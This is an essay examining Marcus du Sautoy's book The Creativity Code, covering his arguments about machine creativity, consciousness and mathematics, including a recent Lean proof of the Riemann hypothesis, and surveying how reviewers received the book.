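De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should be intelligible and shareable and should give people understanding. For most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and could then pass them on. A reader could in principle go through the proof alone and accept the theorem without trusting anyone. A formal proof can be correct without being intelligible or shareable or giving people understanding, since a machine checks it mechanically. De Toffoli and Duede grant that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, but mathematicians can find these because they understand the arguments.

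Calling the proof "empty" is too strong, given all the theorems that now hold without conditions. The length of the file is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Lean requires the author to spell out every definition and inference. Even a perfectly clear human proof would be tedious to read in that form. It matters more whether people can extract the proof's ideas, and mathematicians are certainly trying. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Thorne eleven days after the announcement. If mathematicians do extract the ideas, De Toffoli and Duede will have little left to object to in this particular proof.

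Much of the disagreement comes from treating mathematics as one activity. Alpöge and Claude proved a theorem that Riemann had chosen, and generations of mathematicians had shown that it was worth choosing by building whole areas of number theory on it. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a proof. This made the problem unusually like a game of Go, with a fixed goal and an automatic way to check success. A machine can be superhuman at problems like this without being able to tell which ones to pose. Explaining a proof is another separate skill, the one du Sautoy has in mind when he calls mathematicians storytellers.

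His argument about choice has therefore held up better through 2026 than his argument about proof, since the autumn's most famous results answered questions that people had asked. This gives his argument only limited support, because most human mathematicians also spend their careers on questions that somebody else posed, and du Sautoy does not call them tools.

### Having something to express

His second reason would apply even to a machine with excellent taste. He told the interviewer for New Humanist's *Marcus Du Sautoy* (2019) that machines will not be creative in the full sense "until there is intention and an inner world" that needs sharing. Set out in steps, the argument is:

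1. To create is to express an inner world that one wants to share.
2. Present machines have no inner world and no wish to share anything.
3. So present machines do not create, and are tools for people who do.

For the first step, du Sautoy draws on the psychologist Carl Rogers, who saw creativity as a need to express and explore one's inner world. He also told Goethe-Institut that creativity probably emerged at about the same time as consciousness, around 40,000 years ago, when people began to paint and a tribe would let one of its members spend days carving a figure out of bone. This is a guess, as he says himself, and it would not prove much if it were right, because two abilities can appear together without one depending on the other.

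The first step also fits novels much better than mathematics. Du Sautoy's case for the symmetrical object he is proudest of rests on surprise and value. He describes the buzz of finding it, but nobody could learn from the object what it is like to be Marcus du Sautoy. He could reply that his feelings guided his choice of what to look for. But then his second reason would be the same as his first, and he has already allowed that a machine might learn to choose.

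Few people in 2019 would have disputed the second step. But du Sautoy gives no way to check it, and he stresses how hard it is to know what another person's experience is like, let alone a machine's.

The Spectator Australia quotes du Sautoy's conclusion that "all the creativity in machines is being initiated and driven by the human code". People did start AlphaGo off, but that doesn't mean they supplied all the creativity in it. Du Sautoy recognises this elsewhere. When the Goethe-Institut asked who should get the credit for an AI's work, he replied, "Do you credit the parents of Picasso for his paintings?"

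This argument also does not match the book's opening. In the first chapter, du Sautoy defines creativity as "the drive to come up with something" new, surprising and valuable. But the Lovelace Test, which he sets out a page or two later, does not require the machine to have wanted to make anything. He returns to the drive only at the end of the book, in the form of consciousness.

Wolf makes two objections to this. First, if creativity requires consciousness, the Lovelace Test is insufficient, because a machine could meet all its conditions and still not be creative. Second, du Sautoy did not need to study AI to reach his conclusion, because it follows from the beliefs that only conscious beings create and that today's programs are not conscious.

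Du Sautoy's best defence is to separate a creative work from a creator. The Lovelace Test would then test whether a process with no inner life can produce something new, surprising and valuable. Answering that required looking at actual programs, which is how du Sautoy found move 37. Consciousness would matter to the separate question of whether there is anyone to call the creator. On this reading he can describe AlphaGo's move as a "truly creative act", as he does, and still call AlphaGo a tool. The Riemann proof fits too, since its value does not depend on whether Claude wanted to find it. But du Sautoy would have to give up his opening definition, because the drive to create could no longer be part of what makes a work creative.

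### Conscious machines and "evil AI"

Du Sautoy sees no barrier in principle to a conscious machine. He told Goethe-Institut that consciousness is "nothing magical" and comes from some mix of mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. In the New Humanist interview, he borrows a model from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that numbers can encode statements about numbers, so an arithmetical statement can in effect refer to itself. Hofstadter suggested that the brain does something similar when it thinks about itself, and du Sautoy thinks a machine might too. But the brain took millions of years to evolve, and he is unsure how much engineers can shorten the process.

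Du Sautoy expects machines to become conscious suddenly, like water turning to steam, and he expects their creativity to reveal the change. Silicon Reckoner quotes a line from the book in which he writes that a conscious machine "will want to tell us what it's like". He compares novels to brain scanners because they let people see into one another's minds, and he thinks people will need a machine's stories to see into its mind.

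The plan to use a machine's novel to find out whether the machine is conscious is circular. If only conscious machines create, people have to know whether a machine is conscious before they can call its novel creative. Also, a program trained on human writing has learned from many descriptions of inner lives, and it can produce another whether or not it has an inner life of its own.

Du Sautoy also hopes that stories will ease fears of an "evil AI" that takes over the world, by helping people understand machines and machines understand people. He told Penn about a team that trained a program on human stories and then let it choose its way through a branching plot. It avoided the horrific options and took a path that people responded to. He connects this with Ian McEwan's remark after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that the hijackers might not have gone ahead if they had been able to imagine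 themselves into the passengers' minds.

The experiment shows that a program can learn which way a human storyteller would probably go, but not that it cares what happens to the characters. A machine could also understand people without wishing them well, and one with bad intentions could write a reassuring story. Nor does a machine have to be conscious to do harm. Du Sautoy told New Humanist that programs were already making decisions about jobs and mortgages that nobody fully understood.

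## How did reviewers receive the book?

Most reviewers liked *The Creativity Code*. They thought du Sautoy explained difficult ideas clearly, covered a wide range of topics and was at his best on mathematics. But they disagreed about what he concludes, and some took opposite lessons from the book.

Brian Clegg gave the book five stars on the Popular Science blog in March 2019. He had read about AlphaGo many times, but thought that du Sautoy, who plays Go himself, gave a real feel for why its victory was so shocking. He also found du Sautoy fair about mathematical AI, because the book separates projects that do little for mathematics from those that take over part of a mathematician's work. Jonnie Wolf wrote in the Guardian on 12 March that the book is strongest on mathematics, du Sautoy's own subject, and found the computer art underwhelming. James McConnachie of The Sunday Times (17 February)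 seems to have had the same preference. In the excerpt of his review quoted by the bookseller World of Books, he calls du Sautoy "thoughtful and illuminating" only on how AI thinks and does mathematics.

Clegg enjoyed the music chapters most. He listened to Bach's *Musical Offering* while reading how Frederick the Great challenged Bach to improvise a fugue on a very awkward tune. The painting chapters interested him less because he doubts that anyone can define good modern art, so he finds it hard to worry about what a machine can do with it. His one complaint about the mathematics was that du Sautoy keeps referring to group theory, the study of symmetry, without giving enough background.

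Barbara Kiser's short notice in *Nature* on 19 February was cooler than the book's publicity suggests. Du Sautoy's literary agent quotes *Nature* as calling the book an "absorbing study" that is "eloquent and illuminating". The fuller quotation on the Complete Review shows that Kiser applied "eloquent and illuminating" to the journey, "whatever one makes of du Sautoy's final verdict".

Kit Yates picked *The Creativity Code* as one of his five best maths books of the year in an interview published as *The Best Math Books of 2019* (Roell, 2019). He admitted to being "slightly biased", because he had worked for du Sautoy's outreach group at Oxford and du Sautoy had been something of a mentor to him. The book's range impressed him, and he said that du Sautoy was writing outside his main field, "but you can't really tell".

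Reviews in specialist outlets were also favorable. In the journal *Information & Culture*, Jina Hong of the University of California, Irvine, calls the book "thoroughly persuasive" and recommends it as a primer for people who know little about AI. Peter Olszewski, who reviewed it for the Mathematical Association of America on 20 October 2019, was struck by a proof in the Mizar library that there are infinitely many primes. Du Sautoy says that a professional mathematician could not decipher many of the library's proofs, and Olszewski concludes that a machine cannot match the human touch in writing one. He wrongly blames machines for these proofs, which people wrote in a language designed for a computer to check.

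Several reviewers got details about AlphaGo wrong. It beat Lee Sedol four games to one, but the New York Times' *The Future of A.I. According to Three New Books* (2019) gives the score as three games to zero. *On the make* (2019), a review in the Catholic weekly The Tablet that calls the book "lively", gives it as "three games to four". In the Complete Review, M. A. Orthofer writes that AlphaGo began with only the rules and the objective, although the version that beat Lee had first learned from human games. That mistake matters more than a wrong score because it makes the program look more independent of people than it was.

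### Does the book reassure or alarm?

Rachel Riederer wrote in the New York Times (5 May) that the book "argues reassuringly that true creativity belongs to humanity". She relies on a passage in which du Sautoy asks how an algorithm could know which mathematics will cause an "exciting rush of adrenaline". Even stronger support for her reading comes at the end of the book, in lines that Orthofer quotes, where du Sautoy calls today's machines "ventriloquist dummies and mouthpieces" for the human urge to express something.

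The Times of London's reviewer, whom du Sautoy's agent names as Robert Morrison, drew nearly the opposite lesson. In an extract on the World of Books page, he reasons that if human imagination amounts to a code, "sooner or later a machine will crack it", and he adds that du Sautoy has evidence of this happening already. The first chapter gives this view some support by arguing that creative work comes from neurons and follows rules. Du Sautoy also writes there that "we believe" the human code depends on being human, which leaves open whether the belief is true.

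Steven Poole, in The Spectator Australia on 20 April, argued that the word "code" makes computers seem more capable than they are, because if one kind of code can write novels, there seems to be no reason why another should not. Du Sautoy could make his point about neurons without the metaphor, and readers would then be less tempted to conclude that somebody is about to build a creative machine.

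Poole reads the book as an attack on AI hype. He thinks du Sautoy has "subtly but fatally pricked the giant PR bubble" around AI while also celebrating what people and machines can do together. His evidence includes du Sautoy's verdict that music programs can produce muzak "but not quality music", and the lack of any overall narrative in machine-written fiction. The review's headline, *A computer will never write the Brandenburg Concertos*, is a stronger claim than either man makes. Poole says only that AI will remain a potential helper "for the foreseeable future".

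John Thornhill of the Financial Times (1 March) stressed a more hopeful part of the book's argument. According to the Complete Review's extract, he says du Sautoy suggests that machine learning might achieve transformational creativity in some fields. Thornhill was probably referring to passages like the one in the second chapter on the "meta-rule" of dropping a constraint, though du Sautoy does not explain there how a program would choose which constraint to drop.

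A November 2019 review from AMT Lab, which covers technology in the arts, went further than Thornhill. The reviewer thought several algorithms in the book had already reached the transformational level, and gave AlphaGo as an example. The mathematician Michael Harris, who reviewed the book in his newsletter Silicon Reckoner, reports that du Sautoy classes AlphaGo's play as exploratory and has not yet seen a machine transform anything. Harris's account fits Boden's definitions better, because AlphaGo broke with centuries of convention about good play but never changed the rules of Go.

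We can reconcile most of these readings by separating what machines do now from what they might do one day. Riederer is right that du Sautoy reserves true creativity for people at present, but she makes this sound permanent, whereas he thinks a conscious machine could create. The Times's reviewer is right about the long run but goes too far in saying machines are already cracking the code, at least if du Sautoy's last chapter is his considered view. Du Sautoy caused some of the confusion himself by calling a move by AlphaGo a "truly creative act" but still classing such machines as tools at the end.

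### What did they complain about?

Wolf objected that du Sautoy did not need to study AI to reach his conclusion. Poole thought the book's interest lay in its tour of the laboratories, regardless of the answer it reached.

Orthofer graded the book B on 23 April. He praised its "admirably clear discussion" but already knew many of the examples from the news, such as the victory of IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and thought du Sautoy rarely went much deeper. He also wished du Sautoy had speculated more about the future.

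The American edition that Orthofer read has some diagrams and musical examples but no reproductions of the paintings it describes. The contents page of the British edition lists two pages of "Illustrations", which may be only picture credits. Orthofer also found no notes. For instance, du Sautoy gives no source for his claim that people now produce as much data in two days as they did from the dawn of civilisation until 2003. The book has a selected bibliography, but it is little help for checking a particular number.

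The lack of notes is a more serious fault than the lack of pictures. AMT Lab's reviewer, for example, thought that visitors to the Art Basel fair had seen and preferred the images by Elgammal's network, but only the human paintings in that study came from the fair. A determined reader could have discovered this, because the one pointer to online images that Orthofer found in the text leads to Elgammal's paper. For most of the book's other claims, the reader would have to guess which item in the bibliography to look up.

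Du Sautoy himself admits another limitation, which is that nearly all the art, music and literature he discusses is Western, because that is what he grew up with. He suspects that the challenge for machines is the same in every culture, but says it would be fascinating to know whether they can capture art from elsewhere more easily. Poole, Orthofer and Harris don't discuss this limitation.

Sam Sacks, the fiction columnist of the Wall Street Journal, gave the harshest judgement of the art described in the book. In his review, *The Creativity Code by Marcus du Sautoy*, he calls the book "lucid" and "genial" but the things it describes "almost sublimely, stupid". A magazine had commissioned the review some years earlier but never ran it. Open Letters Review published it on 31 March 2023, when AI in the arts was back in the news.

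Sacks argues that art requires somebody to have wanted it to exist, even if the motive was only to pay alimony. He uses this to defend a music professor who, by David Cope's account, praised a piece lavishly, then called it soulless after learning that Cope's program had produced it. AI enthusiasts cite the story as evidence that people are prejudiced. Sacks replies that a response to art depends on what one believes about it, so it is reasonable for the response to change when the belief does. This is persuasive for portraits and poems, where people want to know what somebody meant. It is less persuasive for Go and mathematics, since Go players admired move 37 knowing that a machine had played it.

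He also thinks du Sautoy plays down money. In his view, Microsoft and Google pay for these projects because they bring good publicity and show off the companies' programming. He expects more from businesses like Wattpad, a website where people publish their own stories, which had more than 500 million uploads and 45 million monthly users when he wrote. Its software studies readers' reactions to find already popular stories that might sell as books or films. People still write the stories, so this too is a partnership between people and machines, but it rewards writers for giving readers more of what they like, whereas du Sautoy hopes that machines will jolt people out of their habits.

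Sacks and Poole disagree about how a game changes once machines can beat people at it. At the end of his Go chapter, du Sautoy says it feels "almost pointless" to aspire to be world champion when a machine will always be better. Poole calls this needlessly gloomy. He argues that computers had been unbeatable at chess for more than a decade, yet people still badly wanted to take Magnus Carlsen's title, and that nobody thinks less of Usain Bolt because a robot on wheels can outrun him. Sacks believes computers have degraded chess, and that being good at it "once signified something". Poole has the better evidence, because he cites what players do. His argument also fits better with du Sautoy's own claim that AlphaGo raised the standard of human play.

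### Is mathematics a job?

Yates and Harris, both mathematicians, disagree about whether du Sautoy is really afraid. Yates, who knows him, told Roell that he didn't think du Sautoy was "genuinely worried about his job". Harris had found some of du Sautoy's earlier writing glib and expected this book to be smooth and detached. Instead, he was convinced that the anxiety was real, and thought it gave the book an emotional force that popular science seldom has. Both may be right, since a professor can feel secure in his job and still fear that his work will become pointless.

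Harris wrote his review no earlier than mid-2021, since he mentions that the proof assistant Lean had met a challenge from Peter Scholze, who had asked for a computer check of a difficult proof of his own. He called the book "definitely worth reading" and the best account he had seen of how far engineers had got in reproducing human creativity. On mathematics, though, he thought they had "very little to show for their efforts", which was a fair summary at the time. Computers had checked proofs that people already had, such as that of the Four Colour Theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. Harris, like du Sautoy, was unimpressed by the attempt to generate new proofs for the Mizar library.

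Harris objects mainly to the word "job". Du Sautoy worries about whether the "job" of mathematician will still be open to humans, and Harris thinks this treats the loss of paid work and the loss of meaning as one problem. He regards the loss of paid work as a political crisis, and wants democratic oversight of such decisions in place of control by the "obscenely wealthy owners and managers" of a few corporations. He sees mathematics as one of the many ways people give their lives meaning, and thinks a machine cannot take that away by proving theorems faster. Du Sautoy quotes the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who expects that if computers could prove every theorem now known, people would find other problems that computers can't solve and call those "mathematics". Harris agrees, and adds that stopping people from doing this would require force, which for the foreseeable future would come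 from other people.

Harris attributes du Sautoy's use of the word "job" to a "neoliberal mindset", by which he means the assumption that mathematics is worth whatever the market will pay for it. The evidence for this is thin. Harris accepts that du Sautoy doesn't really think of mathematics as a job, and notes that du Sautoy twice complains about companies hyping AI to increase their profits. People also say "job" when they mean a role or a calling.

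The distinction between work and meaning is useful, but Harris draws it too sharply. Research mathematics takes years of training and long stretches of uninterrupted time, which most people can have only if somebody pays them. Harris's own example, a joke by the mathematician John Conway, shows this. Conway once said the public would be disgusted to see what he actually did all day for "good money". Harris replies that Conway was creating, and he wishes du Sautoy had said that the book's last chapter, on why people create, contains every reason to pay Conway for it instead of Google or DeepMind. But if Conway deserved his salary for creating, it matters a good deal whether mathematics remains a job.
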